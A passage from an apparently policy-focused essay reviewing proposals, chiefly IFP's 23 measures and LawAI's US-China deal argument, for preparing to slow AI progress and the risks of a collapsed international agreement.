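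The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends 23 preparatory measures, most of which should be worth doing even if automated research proves harmless. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, would get at least $84 million a year, place staff in AI companies and draw up guidelines for handling rapid progress. Companies would have to publish how they manage the risks, and report incidents to the government. CAISI and industry would build a data centre whose use outsiders could verify, and develop other technology for checking compliance with international agreements. IFP also wants better protection against cyberattacks and pandemics.

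This list is sensible, but nearly everything on it would only make a slowdown possible. IFP leaves CAISI to set the thresholds and doesn't argue that current automation justifies acting on them. If progress is as fast as METR's estimate suggests, the government could still be setting up the institutions when it needs them. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already, with little preparation, require its companies to slow down, and it recommends trying out the milder measures now.

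Two of IFP's aims may also conflict: extending America's lead over China with tighter chip controls, and working with China to manage the risks. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that the more China expects the United States to hold it back in the long run, the less reason it has to make a deal. It suggests offering to lift those restrictions in exchange for both countries slowing down. Neither government seemed eager in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

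Without an international agreement, American companies can wait only so long before China catches up. The AI Futures Project puts their lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need around a year to catch up if they stopped, because it learns so much from American models. An agreement could lengthen the transition by years or even decades, but it would have to last. While it held, companies might keep buying chips that they weren't allowed to use for making AI more capable. If the agreement then collapsed, they could start using all of those chips at once, and the rest of the transition might be shorter than if nobody had slowed down.
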